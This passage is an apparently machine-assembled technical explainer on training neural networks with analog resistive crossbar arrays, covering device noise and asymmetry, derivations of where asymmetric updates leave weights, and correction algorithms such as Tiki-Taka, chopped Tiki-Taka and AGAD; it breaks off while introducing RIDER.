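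Noise and asymmetry are the imperfections most likely to compound each other. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training*, point out that random fluctuations with a mean of zero do not cancel on asymmetric devices. Each device drifts toward its own conductance. More noise causes more unnecessary pulses in both directions, and each opposing pair adds slightly to the drift.

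Gokmen and Vlasov then looked for a combination of imperfections that lowers accuracy by at most 0.3 points in total. They set the three variations to 30%, which they considered the worst that a modern manufacturing process would produce, and assumed that the circuits remove any shared imbalance. With these settings, the 0.3-point limit allowed a 2% variation between devices in the ratio of upward to downward steps, together with 6% read noise. Reducing the read noise to 2.5% raises the allowable ratio variation to 4%.

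### Where each kind of error enters

**Read noise** disturbs the result of a product but doesn't change the stored weights. In the forward product, it makes a layer's outputs slightly wrong. In the backward product, it corrupts the errors that determine the updates, and the limit on noise is six times tighter than in the forward product.

Thermal noise in the devices and shot noise, which arises because current consists of separate charges, are unavoidable when reading the array. For the backward product on a tile with 4,096 devices a side, Gokmen and Vlasov calculated 7.0 nanovolts per root hertz of thermal noise and 3.1 of shot noise. These combine to about 7.7, slightly above their limit of 7.6 for total noise, which leaves no room for noise from the amplifier. A longer measurement would allow more noise, which is why they had already chosen 80 nanoseconds per product instead of 20.

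**Write noise** changes the stored weight, and the error remains until later updates correct it. It includes cycle variation and the randomness of the coinciding pulses. Bhatt and colleagues measured a cycle variation of about 10% in one direction and 30–40% in the other on a flash-memory device. When they simulated training with these values, the network classified 97.9% of MNIST images correctly, less than a percentage point below the accuracy with exact arithmetic. The review *RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware* describes on-chip training as highly sensitive to both write noise and update symmetry. The simulations support this much more strongly for symmetry than for write noise.

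Half-voltage pulses, which reach a device when only its row or column is pulsed, can also cause writing errors. They outnumber coinciding pulses in real training, so even a tiny response to each one could build up. The ReRAM devices with 27 states withstood more than 100,000 half-voltage pulses.

Devices may vary in step size, range or symmetric point, but only variation in the symmetric point biases each device's updates in a direction specific to that device.

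**Drift** and **loss of stored conductance** change the weights between updates. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) reports that the amorphous phase in PCM slowly relaxes, which makes its resistance drift, while in ReRAM the spread of conductances around their intended values widens with time. Training can compensate for these slow changes because it keeps correcting the weights, but it does not correct a fixed reference array. Rasch and colleagues found that one training algorithm lost considerable accuracy when its reference values were off by only a few percent.

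The clearest test of lost conductance used a different kind of device, a cell that stores a weight as charge on a capacitor. Kim, Gokmen and colleagues (2017) designed the cell in *Analog CMOS-based Resistive Processing Unit for Deep Neural Network Training*. Its upward and downward steps match well near the middle of the range, but the charge leaks away. They simulated the leak as an exponential decay of all weights toward zero and expressed its time constant as a number of training images.

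With a time constant of 10,000 images, a weight that received no updates would lose 99.75% of its value in one pass through MNIST. The network still reached an error of about 20% in the first ten passes. When the learning rate was then halved, the updates became too weak to offset the decay, and the error rose again. With a time constant of a million images, the loss is about 6% per pass. Kim and colleagues consider this time constant the minimum for competitive accuracy, although the error still rose slowly after the twentieth pass. Differences of up to 30% between devices did no harm.

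At 200 nanoseconds per image, training on a million images takes 0.2 seconds. Memory products, by contrast, usually have to hold their data for ten years at 85 °C. Training time would grow in proportion to the time per image, and a longer run with smaller updates would need even slower decay.

### Convolutional and recurrent networks

The combination of device imperfections that a fully connected network tolerated in 2016 did not carry over directly to convolutional networks. With 30% variations, a 2% variation in the step ratio and 6% read noise, the fully connected network had reached an error of 2.3%. When Gokmen and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with the same devices, its error stayed between 10% and 20%, compared with 0.8% with exact arithmetic.

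The trouble came mainly from the last layer and had two causes. The first was read noise. Errors shrink as a network improves, and when the largest is 0.01, the results of the backward product are too small to distinguish from the noise, which still has a standard deviation of 0.06. Dividing all errors by the largest one before the product and multiplying the results by it afterward reduces the effective noise in this example to 0.0006. The second cause was clipping. The readout circuits cut off outputs above 12, so two digits whose outputs both exceed 12 get the same probability. The chip can avoid this by halving the inputs and repeating the product until nothing is clipped. Each remedy alone left the classification error at about 10%, but both together reduced it to 1.7%.

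Most of the remaining accuracy loss came from the devices. Removing all device-to-device and cycle-to-cycle variation lowered the error to 1.05%, and removing only the variation in the ratio of upward to downward steps had a very similar effect. The convolutional layers were the most sensitive. Because manufacturing cannot eliminate the variation, Gokmen and colleagues used 13 devices for each weight in the second convolutional layer. Averaging over the 13 devices reduces the variation by a factor of √13, or about 3.6.

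Raising the pulse probability for errors and lowering it for inputs also helps, and it doesn't alter the average update. Late in training, many inputs are close to 1 while the errors are close to 0. Without the adjustment, a rare pulse from an error coincides with pulses from many inputs and changes a whole row of weights at once. With one pulse slot per update, the adjustment lowered the error rate from 1.3% to 1.1%, and the 13 devices per weight lowered it further to 0.8%, the same as with exact arithmetic.

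Recurrent networks tolerated less device imperfection. In *Training LSTM Networks With Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, Gokmen, Rasch and Haensch (2018) simulated networks that read text one character at a time, keep a memory of what came before and predict the next character. They trained the networks on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel. The largest network had 3.4 million weights, and one pass through the text took at least a thousand times as much computation as a pass through MNIST.

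With the 2016 devices and 5-bit inputs, the larger networks did worse than the smaller ones, the opposite of what happens with exact arithmetic. Finer inputs of 7 bits restored the normal order but left a gap to exact arithmetic. Gokmen and colleagues then removed the imperfections selectively:

- Removing the 30% variations in step size and range made no difference.
- Quadrupling the number of states made almost none.
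- Removing the 2% variation in the ratio of upward to downward steps closed much of the gap, and after that more states helped as well.

A mismatch that was harmless on MNIST had become the main limit. The randomness did have a small benefit. With exact arithmetic, the largest network began to memorize its training text unless dropout, a common technique, switched off a random 40% of its neurons at each step. The analog version avoided this even without dropout, though it never quite matched the accuracy of exact arithmetic.

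### Newer tests and the limits of MNIST

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements*, repeated the test of cycle variation with asymmetric devices. They used a fully connected network with the same layer sizes as in 2016 and a convolutional one, both on MNIST:

| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 98.2% | 99.1% |
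| In-array updates, 10% cycle variation | 97.2% | 92.7% |
| In-array updates, 120% cycle variation | 96.2% | 91.6% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that cycle variation has no significant effect. This slightly understates the effect, because a loss of one percentage point is three times what Gokmen and Vlasov allowed. But the convolutional network had already lost more than six points at the lowest noise level, and an algorithm that compensates for asymmetry recovered nearly all of them, reaching at least 98.7% accuracy at every noise level.

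They also varied how strongly the step size depends on the weight. In the common ReRAM model, where upward steps shrink in proportion to the distance from the upper limit, plain in-array training of the fully connected network failed, with accuracy below 15%, close to guessing among ten digits. When the steps shrank only with the square root of that distance, accuracy reached 96.0–97.4%. Asymmetry is thus at least as much of a problem as it was in 2016, and a realistic device can far exceed the limit.

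The evidence for larger image networks is limited. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, to sort pictures into 100 categories. Plain in-array updates reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for digital training. Only the last layer was analog, and the network had already been trained on another large set of images, so the experiment cannot show how errors build up when every layer is trained on crossbars from the start.

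MNIST accuracy is particularly insensitive to small errors, because a digit counts as correct as long as the right output is the largest, even by a small margin. A language model's score instead depends on the exact probability it gives to each next word or character. The 2016 network also received only 1.8 million updates. A longer run gives a small bias more time to act, and a harder task may need weights closer to their best values. The recurrent networks had 15 times as many weights as the MNIST network and already needed better-matched devices, while current language models have billions of weights. The language-model simulations by Wu and colleagues used digital-gradient training, so they do not show what in-array updates would tolerate at that scale.

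## Why does asymmetric switching pull weights away from the optimum?

On an asymmetric device, upward and downward updates cancel somewhere between a weight's best value and the device's symmetric point, rather than at the best value itself. The exact point depends on the device, the noise and the shape of the loss.

### Response functions

Wu, Rasch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing*, describe a device by two response functions, $q_+(w)$ and $q_-(w)$. If training calls for a change $\Delta w$, the device changes by $q_+(w)\,\Delta w$ when $\Delta w$ is positive and by $q_-(w)\,\Delta w$ when it is negative. An ideal device has both functions equal to 1 at every weight. It helps to separate their average from half their difference:

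$$F(w) = \frac{q_-(w)+q_+(w)}{2}, \qquad G(w) = \frac{q_-(w)-q_+(w)}{2}.$$

The update of a whole array, with each weight treated separately, is then

$$W \leftarrow W + \Delta W\cdot F(W) - |\Delta W|\cdot G(W).$$

The first term is the intended change, rescaled. The second contains the absolute value of that change, so it moves the weight in the same direction whether the intended change is an increase or a decrease. On typical devices, $G$ is positive above the symmetric point and negative below it, so the second term always moves the weight toward that point.

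In the ReRAM model from the first section, with a weight range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, the response functions are $q_+ = 1 - w/\tau$ and $q_- = 1 + w/\tau$, so $F = 1$ and $G = w/\tau$. With $\tau = 1$ and a weight of 0.5, a requested increase of 0.01 raises the weight by only 0.005, while a requested decrease of 0.01 lowers it by 0.015. The two requests should cancel out, but together they lower the weight by 0.01.

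Dividing each requested weight change by the right response function would remove the problem, but the circuits would have to read each device and adjust its pulses individually. Wu and colleagues consider this impractical during an update. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) proposes such a correction together with program-and-verify, in which the circuit reads each device back after writing it, so the update is no longer parallel.

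### Why the two directions differ in real devices

Raising a device's conductance is often a different physical process from lowering it. Xiao and colleagues attribute the asymmetry in hafnium-oxide ReRAM to unequal formation and rupture of the filament, and the asymmetry in PCM to the difference between crystallization and amorphization.

**ReRAM** saturates because upward and downward switching each weaken as they proceed. At low conductance, most of the voltage falls across a thin gap in the filament, and the strong field quickly moves charged defects into the gap. Once the filament has bridged the gap, further upward pulses only thicken it, and each one adds less conductance. Downward pulses rely heavily on heat from the current, which is greatest when the conductance is high. As the filament thins, the current and heat drop, so the steps shrink. This simplified picture gives response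 functions of the right shape, with $q_+$ falling and $q_-$ rising as the weight increases.

**PCM** becomes more conductive when moderate heat crystallizes part of its amorphous region. Each pulse can extend the crystal a little. To lower the conductance, the circuit has to melt the material and cool it too quickly for it to recrystallize. One such pulse can undo many upward pulses. Wu and colleagues include PCM among the devices their theory covers, but a model of small, smoothly varying steps poorly describes how a single PCM cell's conductance decreases. Pairs of cells that receive only upward pulses, like the flash-memory pairs of Bhatt and colleagues, avoid these abrupt decreases, but the cells eventually reach their conductance limit and need a reset.

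ECRAM switches more symmetrically because the same ions travel the same path in both directions, with no melting and no filament to break. It is still not perfectly symmetric, and Wu and colleagues list it with ReRAM as a device with linear response functions.

Manufacturers may still have reasons to choose ReRAM, the less symmetric device. Wu and colleagues (2025) note that it responds faster and at lower voltage than ECRAM. According to Li and colleagues, ECRAM needs a complicated three-terminal design, uses unstable materials and is incompatible with standard chip manufacturing.

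### Where the weight settles

Let $g$ be the gradient for one training example, meaning the slope of its loss with respect to the weight. Training calls for the change $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Averaged over examples, the device changes by

$$-\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[g]\,F(w) + \mathbb{E}|g|\,G(w)\big).$$

At the optimum, the average gradient $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is zero, but the average magnitude $\mathbb{E}|g|$ is positive unless every gradient is zero, so the weight drifts.

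The resting point is easy to find for a linear device and a loss shaped like a parabola. If the curvature is $\mu$ and the optimum $w^*$, the average gradient is $\mu(w-w^*)$. Write $m$ for the average size of the gradient and hold it constant. The weight stops drifting when

$$\mu(w-w^*) + \frac{m}{\tau}\,w = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{\mu w^*}{\mu + m/\tau}.$$

With $\mu$ = 1, $w^*$ = 0.5, $m$ = 0.2 and $\tau$ = 1, the weight settles at 0.5/1.2, or 0.417.

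Suppose that noise adds 0.2 to the gradient for half of the examples and subtracts 0.2 for the other half. At a weight of 0.417 the average gradient is −0.083, so the individual gradients are 0.117 and −0.283. With a learning rate of 0.01, each example in the first half should decrease the weight by 0.00117, but the device multiplies that decrease by 1.417. Each example in the other half should increase the weight by 0.00283, but the device multiplies that increase by 0.583. Both changes come to 0.00165, so they cancel on average and the weight stays a sixth below its best value.

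In this example, $m$ stays exactly constant because the sizes 0.117 and 0.283 still average 0.2. With bell-shaped noise of the same average size, $m$ would grow slightly as the weight moves off the optimum, and the weight would settle at about 0.413.

The learning rate does not appear in the formula because it multiplies the useful signal and the pull equally. On an ideal device, the weight in this example would jitter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.014 at a learning rate of 0.01, and 0.0045 at 0.001. Smaller steps reduce the jitter on an asymmetric device too, but the offset of 0.083 remains. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained on a least-squares problem in AIHWKit, starting with a learning rate of 0.2 and halving it repeatedly. The error of digital training kept falling, while the analog error stayed much larger and did not improve. Starting from different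 weights gave about the same final error.

Other quantities do matter:

| Change to the example | Weight settles at |
|---|---|
| None | 0.417 |
| Average gradient size 0.02 instead of 0.2 | 0.490 |
| Range ten times as wide | 0.490 |
| Curvature 0.1 instead of 1 | 0.167 |
| Symmetric point at 0.2 instead of 0 | 0.450 |

A weight with low curvature moves furthest from the optimum because the gradient pulling it back is weak. The loss also depends less on such a weight, so the excess loss grows more slowly than the displacement. When the curvature falls to a tenth, the excess loss rises from 0.0035 to 0.0056. The last row shows why devices on one chip should have matching symmetric points. If these points differ, two devices that should hold the same weight will settle at different values.

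### An unintended penalty on large weights

The resting point of the linear device is also the minimum of a different loss, $f(w) + \frac{m}{2\tau}w^2$, where $f$ is the original loss. The extra term penalizes large weights. Engineers often add such a term, called weight decay, to keep a network from memorizing its training data. Here the term is a side effect of the hardware, and the noise and the device determine its strength.

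For devices of other shapes, Wu and colleagues derive the general form in their 2025 paper:

$$f(W) + \langle \Sigma, R_c(W)\rangle, \qquad R(W) = \frac{G(W)}{F(W)}.$$

$\Sigma$ holds the average size of the gradient noise for each weight, and $R_c$ is the integral of the asymmetry ratio $R$. The angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two for each weight and adds up the results. The ratio compares the pull with the useful part of the update, so it explains why the shape of the response curve matters so much. Their simulations use $q_\pm = (1 \mp w/\tau)^\gamma$, in which a larger exponent $\gamma$ makes the device more asymmetric. The table applies this to the worked example:

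| Exponent | $q_+$ at 0.5 | $q_-$ at 0.5 | Ratio $R$ at 0.5 | Weight settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 0.27 | 0.452 |
| 1 (linear) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 3.38 | 0.93 | 0.342 |

This ordering agrees with the MNIST results in the previous section, where plain in-array training worked with an exponent of 0.5 and failed with an exponent of 1.

The penalty formula is an approximation. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization under Persistent State-Dependent Bias*, prove that it is accurate when the optimum lies close to the symmetric point. Their predicted resting point is a weighted average of the optimum and the symmetric point, and any drift remaining there shrinks with the square of the distance between those two points. They also ran 6,000 updates on a single weight at increasing noise levels, and the final weights clustered closer to the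 symmetric point as the noise increased. In ResNet image classifiers, after 200 passes through the training data, the weights in the analog layers lay closer to the symmetric point than after digital training.

A mild penalty need not hurt accuracy. In 2024 Wu and colleagues trained three ResNets on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with the last layer on simulated linear devices. Plain analog training reached accuracies of 93.6%, 93.6% and 95.5%, compared with 93.0%, 93.4% and 95.9% for digital training. Wu and colleagues suggest that analog noise made the networks more robust, though the built-in weight decay might also have helped. In 2025 they used a much harsher device, with an exponent of 3 and a range of −0.1 to 0.1. ResNet-18 reached 84.5% on it, compared with 95.4% for digital training.

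### The error floor

Nobody can calculate the resting point of a whole network this way, so the convergence theorems bound the average squared gradient during training instead. It should approach zero. For linear devices, Wu and colleagues prove that after $K$ updates

$$\text{average squared gradient} \;\le\; \frac{c_1\,\sigma}{(1-r_{\max}^2)\,\sqrt{K}} \;+\; c_2\,\sigma^2 S_K,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise, $r_{\max}$ is the largest size that any weight reaches, as a fraction of $\tau$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ do not depend on $K$. The first term fades as training goes on, as it does on digital hardware, only more slowly. The second is the error floor. Its size depends on

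$$S_K = \text{average over all steps } k \text{ of } \; \frac{r_k^2}{1-r_k^2},$$

in which $r_k$ is the size of the largest weight at step $k$, again as a fraction of $\tau$. If the largest weight stays at a tenth of the range, $S_K$ is 0.01. At half the range it is 0.33, and at nine tenths it is 4.3. One weight near its limit can therefore raise the bound for the entire network, even if all the others are small, so the bound can be quite pessimistic.

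Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the result to general response functions. The floor is again of order $\sigma^2 S_K$, but $S_K$ is now the largest value of $G^2/F$ among all the weights at each step, averaged over training. *On the Convergence Theory of Pipeline Gradient-based Analog In-memory Training* (2024) finds the same kind of floor when several tiles work on different examples at once and update their weights with a delay. Li and colleagues show that coarse steps add a further term.

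Wu and colleagues constructed a case in which the error does reach order $\sigma^2 S_K$, which shows that the floor is real and not just a weakness in the proof of the upper bound. The case uses a parabolic loss and noise with two values, one large and rare, the other small and frequent. With the numbers from the worked example, the noise is about +0.31 in 30% of updates and −0.13 in the rest, and the weight settles at 0.410. A better analysis of plain in-array training therefore cannot remove the floor in general; that requires a different algorithm, such as those in the next section.

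Without noise, asymmetry does not cause an error floor. Wu and colleagues prove that noiseless training reaches a point with zero gradient, although more slowly. The updates vanish at the optimum, and a device that receives no pulses does not drift.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The upper bound for linear devices does not require a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl, so it can apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. It does require a loss that cannot decrease without limit and whose gradient changes smoothly, independent noise with zero mean and limited variance, and weights that stay clear of the ends of their range. The bound is not a direct measure of accuracy. The gradient can be small far from the best weights, and the ResNet results show that a network can classify well despite the bias.

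Convexity matters more for the penalty formula, because the 2026 theorem assumes positive curvature in every direction. A network with two layers of one weight each shows what can happen without that assumption. For an input of 1, its output is the product $ab$ of its weights. The target is 0.25, and the loss is half the squared error, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 solve the task exactly. With the same noise and device as before, $m/\tau$ is 0.2, and the penalized loss is smallest when $ab$ = 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. Both weights shrink to 0.22, far below the 0.417 of the single weight, and the output is a fifth of the target. If $m/\tau$ reaches 0.25, both weights shrink to zero.

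Each weight matters less when the other shrinks, so the layers weaken each other's resistance to the pull. Such a collapse might partly explain why plain training on linear devices left the MNIST network only slightly more accurate than guessing. A one-sixth reduction in every weight would hardly explain that result. However, the calculation keeps $m$ fixed, which is appropriate for hardware noise of constant size. In this network, noise from the choice of examples shrinks along with the weights, which would make a collapse less likely.

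The independence assumption is less of a problem, although the case constructed for the lower bound violates it. The odds of the two noise values change with the weight there, so the noise is not independent from step to step. Fixing the odds at 30% and 70% corrects this without moving the resting point. The simpler example with noise of ±0.2 also has independent noise and an offset of similar size. The pull depends on the average size of the gradients, so when the learning rate is small, correlations between successive examples would mainly affect the jitter.

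The amount of noise left at the end of training matters more. If a network is large enough to fit every training example exactly, its gradient on each example ends up near zero, and the part of the floor that comes from the data disappears, though read noise in the backward product remains. A language model cannot fit ordinary text exactly, because many different words could come next, so its gradients on individual examples stay large even when their average is zero.

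## Which training algorithms correct for asymmetry, and how well?

Most correction methods collect gradients on a second crossbar and transfer them to the weights in small amounts, without changing the devices themselves. In simulations, small networks trained this way come close to the accuracy of digital training, even on strongly asymmetric devices. The methods differ mainly in how they handle errors in the stored symmetric points.

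### Zero-shifting

Zero-shifting, the calibration mentioned in the first section, stores each device's symmetric point in the reference array. In *Zero-shifting Technique for Deep Neural Network Training on Resistive Cross-point Arrays*, Kim, Rasch and colleagues (2019) do this before training starts. Alternating pulses bring all devices in the array close to their symmetric points simultaneously, and the circuit then copies their conductances to the reference array.

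In the linear ReRAM model with a granularity of 0.001, each pair of pulses shrinks the distance to the symmetric point by 0.2%. A device that starts 0.5 away needs about 3,900 pulses to come within 0.01. With the 5-nanosecond pulses that Kim and colleagues used on a hafnium-oxide ReRAM device, this takes about 20 microseconds for an entire array. Copying is harder because the circuit has to write each reference device and read it back until the value is right.

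Kim and colleagues simulated the fully connected MNIST network from 2016. The correction kept the error below 3% wherever the symmetric point lay, whereas without it the lowest error they could reach rose steeply as the symmetric point moved away from zero. A symmetric point above zero did more harm than one below. The network's sigmoid neurons have only positive outputs, so weights that drift upward make every sum positive. When the neurons' outputs could take both signs, the difference largely disappeared. This effect may explain why Gokmen and Vlasov saw training fluctuate when the imbalance went one way but not the other.

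Zero-shifting does not remove the asymmetry, so weights still drift, but toward zero. The errors below 3% are the best results from a search over step sizes and weight ranges, and that search included nearly linear devices. Zero-shifting alone is not enough on a more asymmetric device.

### Tiki-Taka

Gokmen and Haensch (2019) introduced Tiki-Taka in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*. It uses two zero-shifted arrays per layer. The algorithm gathers gradients in array $A$ and slowly transfers them to array $C$, which ends up holding the trained weights.

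```
for each training example:
    y = (C + γA) x                     forward product
    z = (C + γA)ᵀ δ                    backward product
    A ← A + η δxᵀ                      in-array update
    after every n examples:
        v = column t of A              one extra product
        column t of C ← column t of C + λv     one extra in-array update
        t ← next column (after the last, back to the first)
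```

The circuit reads a column of $A$ by applying an input to that column alone. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much $A$ contributes to the network's weights during training. In the simulations, training worked with both $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$.

The effect of a transfer can be seen on the single weight from the previous section, which has a best value of 0.5 and gradient noise of ±0.2, and which plain in-array updates leave at 0.417. Suppose $C$ holds 0.4, $A$ holds 0 and $\gamma$ = 0. Gokmen and Haensch used $\eta$ = 0.01 and $\lambda$ = 0.02 for MNIST and transferred one column after every image. The first layer has 785 columns, so each element of $A$ gathers gradients from 785 images between transfers.

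1. At a weight of 0.4, the gradients are 0.1 for half of the examples and −0.3 for the others. On average they raise the element of $A$ by 0.001 per example, while the asymmetry pulls it back by 0.2% of its value. After 785 examples it has reached 0.396.
2. The transfer asks for a change of 0.02 × 0.396 = 0.0079. At 0.4, the device in $C$ makes only 60% of an upward change, so the weight rises by 0.0048.
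3. The element of $A$ keeps its value and climbs to 0.46 over the next 785 examples. The second transfer adds 0.0055.
4. As the weight approaches 0.5, the average gradient vanishes. The asymmetry then drains the element of $A$ back to zero, and the transfers die out.

Asymmetry is useful in $A$ because it makes the old gradients stored there decay. *Neural Network Training with Asymmetric Crosspoint Elements* (2022) describes this with a mechanical analogy in which the two arrays together minimize a total energy and the asymmetry acts much like friction.

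A small error remains because $C$ is asymmetric too and random fluctuations in $A$ still reach it. In this example, the weight ends up about 0.003 below its best value, compared with 0.083 for plain updates. Read noise of 0.06 during the transfers would raise the error to about 0.006.

Gokmen and Haensch simulated linear devices with a range of −0.6 to 0.6 and 1,200 states. Step sizes varied by 30% between devices and again by 30% between pulses. They assumed perfect zero-shifting for all the analog results in this table of test errors:

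| Network, trained on MNIST | Digital | Plain in-array updates | Tiki-Taka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2.0% | about 15% | about 2% |
| Convolutional | 0.8% | about 8% | 1.0% |

The remaining 0.2 points in the convolutional network have causes other than asymmetry, since plain updates on perfectly symmetric devices did no better. In a recurrent network trained on *War and Peace*, Tiki-Taka greatly improved on plain updates but did not match symmetric devices until Gokmen and Haensch cut the read noise in the transfers by a factor of ten.

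Tiki-Taka needs a second array with its own reference, so it can double the chip area unless manufacturers stack the arrays. Each transfer adds two operations to the usual three. Transferring after every example adds about 67% to the time, and transferring after every fifth example adds about 13%. In the first convolutional layer, which makes 576 updates per image, the extra time is negligible. Tiki-Taka does not directly suit PCM, because decreases in PCM conductance are abrupt.

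In 2024 Wu and colleagues proved that Tiki-Taka has no error floor on linear devices. Their bound on the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ updates. The proof requires the gradient noise to be large enough, because this noise returns $A$ to its symmetric point.

### Version 2: a digital filter

Gokmen (2021), in *Enabling Training of Neural Networks on Noisy Hardware*, dealt with the read noise by adding a digital matrix $H$ between the two arrays. The in-array updates to $A$ stay the same, but the network now uses only $C$ for its forward and backward products. A transfer works as follows:

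1. The circuit reads one column of $A$.
2. Digital logic multiplies the result by a learning rate and adds it to the same column of $H$.
3. Wherever an entry of $H$ passes 1 or −1, the matching device in $C$ receives a single pulse in that direction, and the entry returns to zero.

Suppose an element of $A$ stays at 0.05 and each reading has noise of 0.06. A single reading has the wrong sign about one time in five. With a learning rate of 1, twenty readings add up to 1.0 with noise of 0.27, so the pulse almost certainly goes in the right direction.

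On the same recurrent network, with 1,200 states and full read noise, version 2 matched plain training on symmetric devices. Gokmen also tested it on far coarser devices, with 15 states and a cycle variation of 100%, after modifying the filter to require more evidence for a reversal of direction than for another step the same way. After 200 passes, the test loss was 1.57, compared with 1.32 for digital training and 4.46 for guessing. A loss of 1.57 corresponds to choosing among 4.8 equally likely characters on average, and 1.32 to choosing among 3.7.

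$H$ has as many entries as the weight matrix, but it can be stored in ordinary memory outside the chip because each transfer involves only one column. Gokmen estimates that the filter adds less than 20% to the digital computation and memory traffic when there is a transfer every five examples.

### What a wrong reference does

Both versions of Tiki-Taka depend on accurate references for $A$. Suppose that a device's symmetric point lies 0.1 above the stored reference. Transfers stop when the device reads zero, but at that reading the asymmetry pushes it upward. Only an opposing gradient can hold it there, so the weight in the example settles at 0.52 instead of 0.5. In general, for a reference error $s$ on a linear device, the weight is off by

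$$\frac{m\,s}{\mu\,\tau},$$

where $m$ is the average gradient size, $\mu$ the curvature and $\tau$ the limit of the weight range. An error of 0.5 moves the weight to 0.6, further from its best value than plain updates would leave it.

In 2025 Wu and colleagues saw the same reversal in a simulation. Tiki-Taka clearly beat plain updates when the symmetric point was at zero. When they moved that point by 10 to 30% of $\tau$, Tiki-Taka's error grew sharply and eventually exceeded that of plain updates.

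Gokmen and Haensch found no loss of accuracy on MNIST when reference errors had a standard deviation of up to 0.01. They describe this as an accuracy of a few percent, but 0.01 is 0.8% of their weight range of 1.2.

In their 2024 paper, Rasch and colleagues measured how well version 2 tolerates reference errors. They had a layer with 400 simulated 20-state devices learn a set of target weights. With perfect references, the weights ended up about 5% off, compared with more than 25% for plain updates. Reference errors of 5% of the conductance range raised the weight error to about 9%. Programming errors in ReRAM are generally at least 5 to 10% of the range, so Rasch and colleagues consider version 2 unrealistic with current devices, particularly for larger networks.

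### Canceling the error with sign flips

Rasch and colleagues borrowed their solution from amplifier design, where a "chopper" repeatedly reverses a signal to separate it from a constant error. In chopped Tiki-Taka, the circuit flips the sign of a column's inputs before they update $A$, then restores the original sign of the reading during the transfer. It switches the flipping on and off at random or at fixed intervals.

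Suppose a steady gradient moves a device in $A$ to 0.3 above its symmetric point, which again lies 0.1 above the reference. In a normal period the device reads 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. In a flipped period the gradient pushes it the other way, and it reads −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, which becomes 0.2 after the sign is restored. The two readings average 0.3, so the reference error cancels. The pull toward the symmetric point does not reverse with the inputs, because it depends only on the size of the updates.

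The rest of the method is the same as version 2, and the only additional data are the current signs. After each flip, a device needs time to cross over, and until it does, some readings have the wrong sign. Devices with many states cross over more slowly, so chopping corrects their references less well. On 20-state devices, chopping tolerated reference errors of up to about 25% of the range.

In the other method, Analog Gradient Accumulation with Dynamic reference (AGAD), digital logic keeps a running average of the device's readings and saves it at each flip. It then uses the saved value as the reference, subtracting it from all readings in the next period. In the example, the saved value is 0.4 and the next period's reading is −0.2, so the difference is −0.6, or 0.6 with the sign restored. Both values contain the same error of 0.1, so the subtraction removes the error and doubles the signal.

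AGAD therefore needs no reference array for $A$ and no calibration of it. It also works on nearly symmetric devices such as ECRAM. Version 2 and chopped Tiki-Taka perform worse as devices become more symmetric, because they rely on $A$ returning quickly to its symmetric point.

The table gives Rasch and colleagues' time estimates for one update of a 512 × 512 matrix. The array counts leave out any reference for the weights themselves.

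| Method | Analog arrays | Digital matrices | Time per update | Reference error tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain in-array updates | 1 | 0 | 30.9 ns | – |
| Tiki-Taka, version 2 | 3 | 1 | 56.3 ns | less than 5% of range |
| Chopped Tiki-Taka | 3 | 1 | 56.3 ns | about 25% of range |
| AGAD | 2 | 3 | 62.1 ns | no limit found |

The estimates assume 5-nanosecond pulses, 40-nanosecond products, a transfer every two examples and 175 billion digital operations per second for each array. The forward and backward products take another 80 nanoseconds, so AGAD makes the three matrix operations about 28% slower than plain updates do. Digital-gradient training would need about 3,000 nanoseconds per update under the same assumptions. The times in the table include only one of the two pulse phases, but the formulas in the paper's methods section include both. With both phases, an AGAD update would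 take about 90 nanoseconds, still more than thirty times faster than a digital-gradient update.

Rasch and colleagues then trained the two MNIST networks and the recurrent network on simulated devices with 20 states. With perfect references, all three corrected methods came close to digital accuracy. With large reference errors, Tiki-Taka version 2 failed, chopped Tiki-Taka worked until the errors became too large, and AGAD was unaffected. Both new methods had lower test errors than digital training, but only with zero-shifting on the weight array, and their test errors rose somewhat without it. AGAD therefore removes the need to calibrate $A$, but calibrating the weights still helps.

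All these methods concentrate the wear on the gradient array, $A$. In the convolutional network, the busiest devices in AGAD's gradient array received between 0.5 and 4 pulses per image, while the busiest weight devices received at most 0.0004. Over thirty passes through MNIST, that would give up to 7 million pulses for a gradient device and about 700 for a weight device. Rasch and colleagues note that current ReRAM cannot survive many millions of pulses. ECRAM and capacitors can, and AGAD also works with their more symmetric response. A leaky capacitor might be good enough, because AGAD's gradient array has to hold its values for only 100 to 1,000 examples.

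### Residual learning and symmetric-point tracking

In 2025 Wu and colleagues reinterpreted Tiki-Taka as residual learning. The main array holds the current weights, and the second array learns the residual, which is the correction those weights still need. The network computes with both arrays, which corresponds to a positive $\gamma$ in the pseudocode. If $C$ holds 0.4 in the earlier example and $\gamma$ is 1, the ideal residual is 0.1. Asymmetry keeps $A$ at 0.083, so the network already uses a weight of 0.483. Transfers then move the correction into $C$, and the residual shrinks to zero.

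This view led to a proof that training converges for devices with general response functions, not just linear ones. The proof still assumes that zero-shifting places the symmetric points of the residual array exactly at zero. This family includes the algorithm that restored the convolutional network's accuracy in the tests of cycle variation, and Li and colleagues' method, which uses several tiles per weight matrix.

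Xiao and colleagues extended residual learning so that it estimates the symmetric points during training. Their method, RIDER, keeps a digital moving average $Q$ of the residual array and uses the difference $A - Q$ as the residual:

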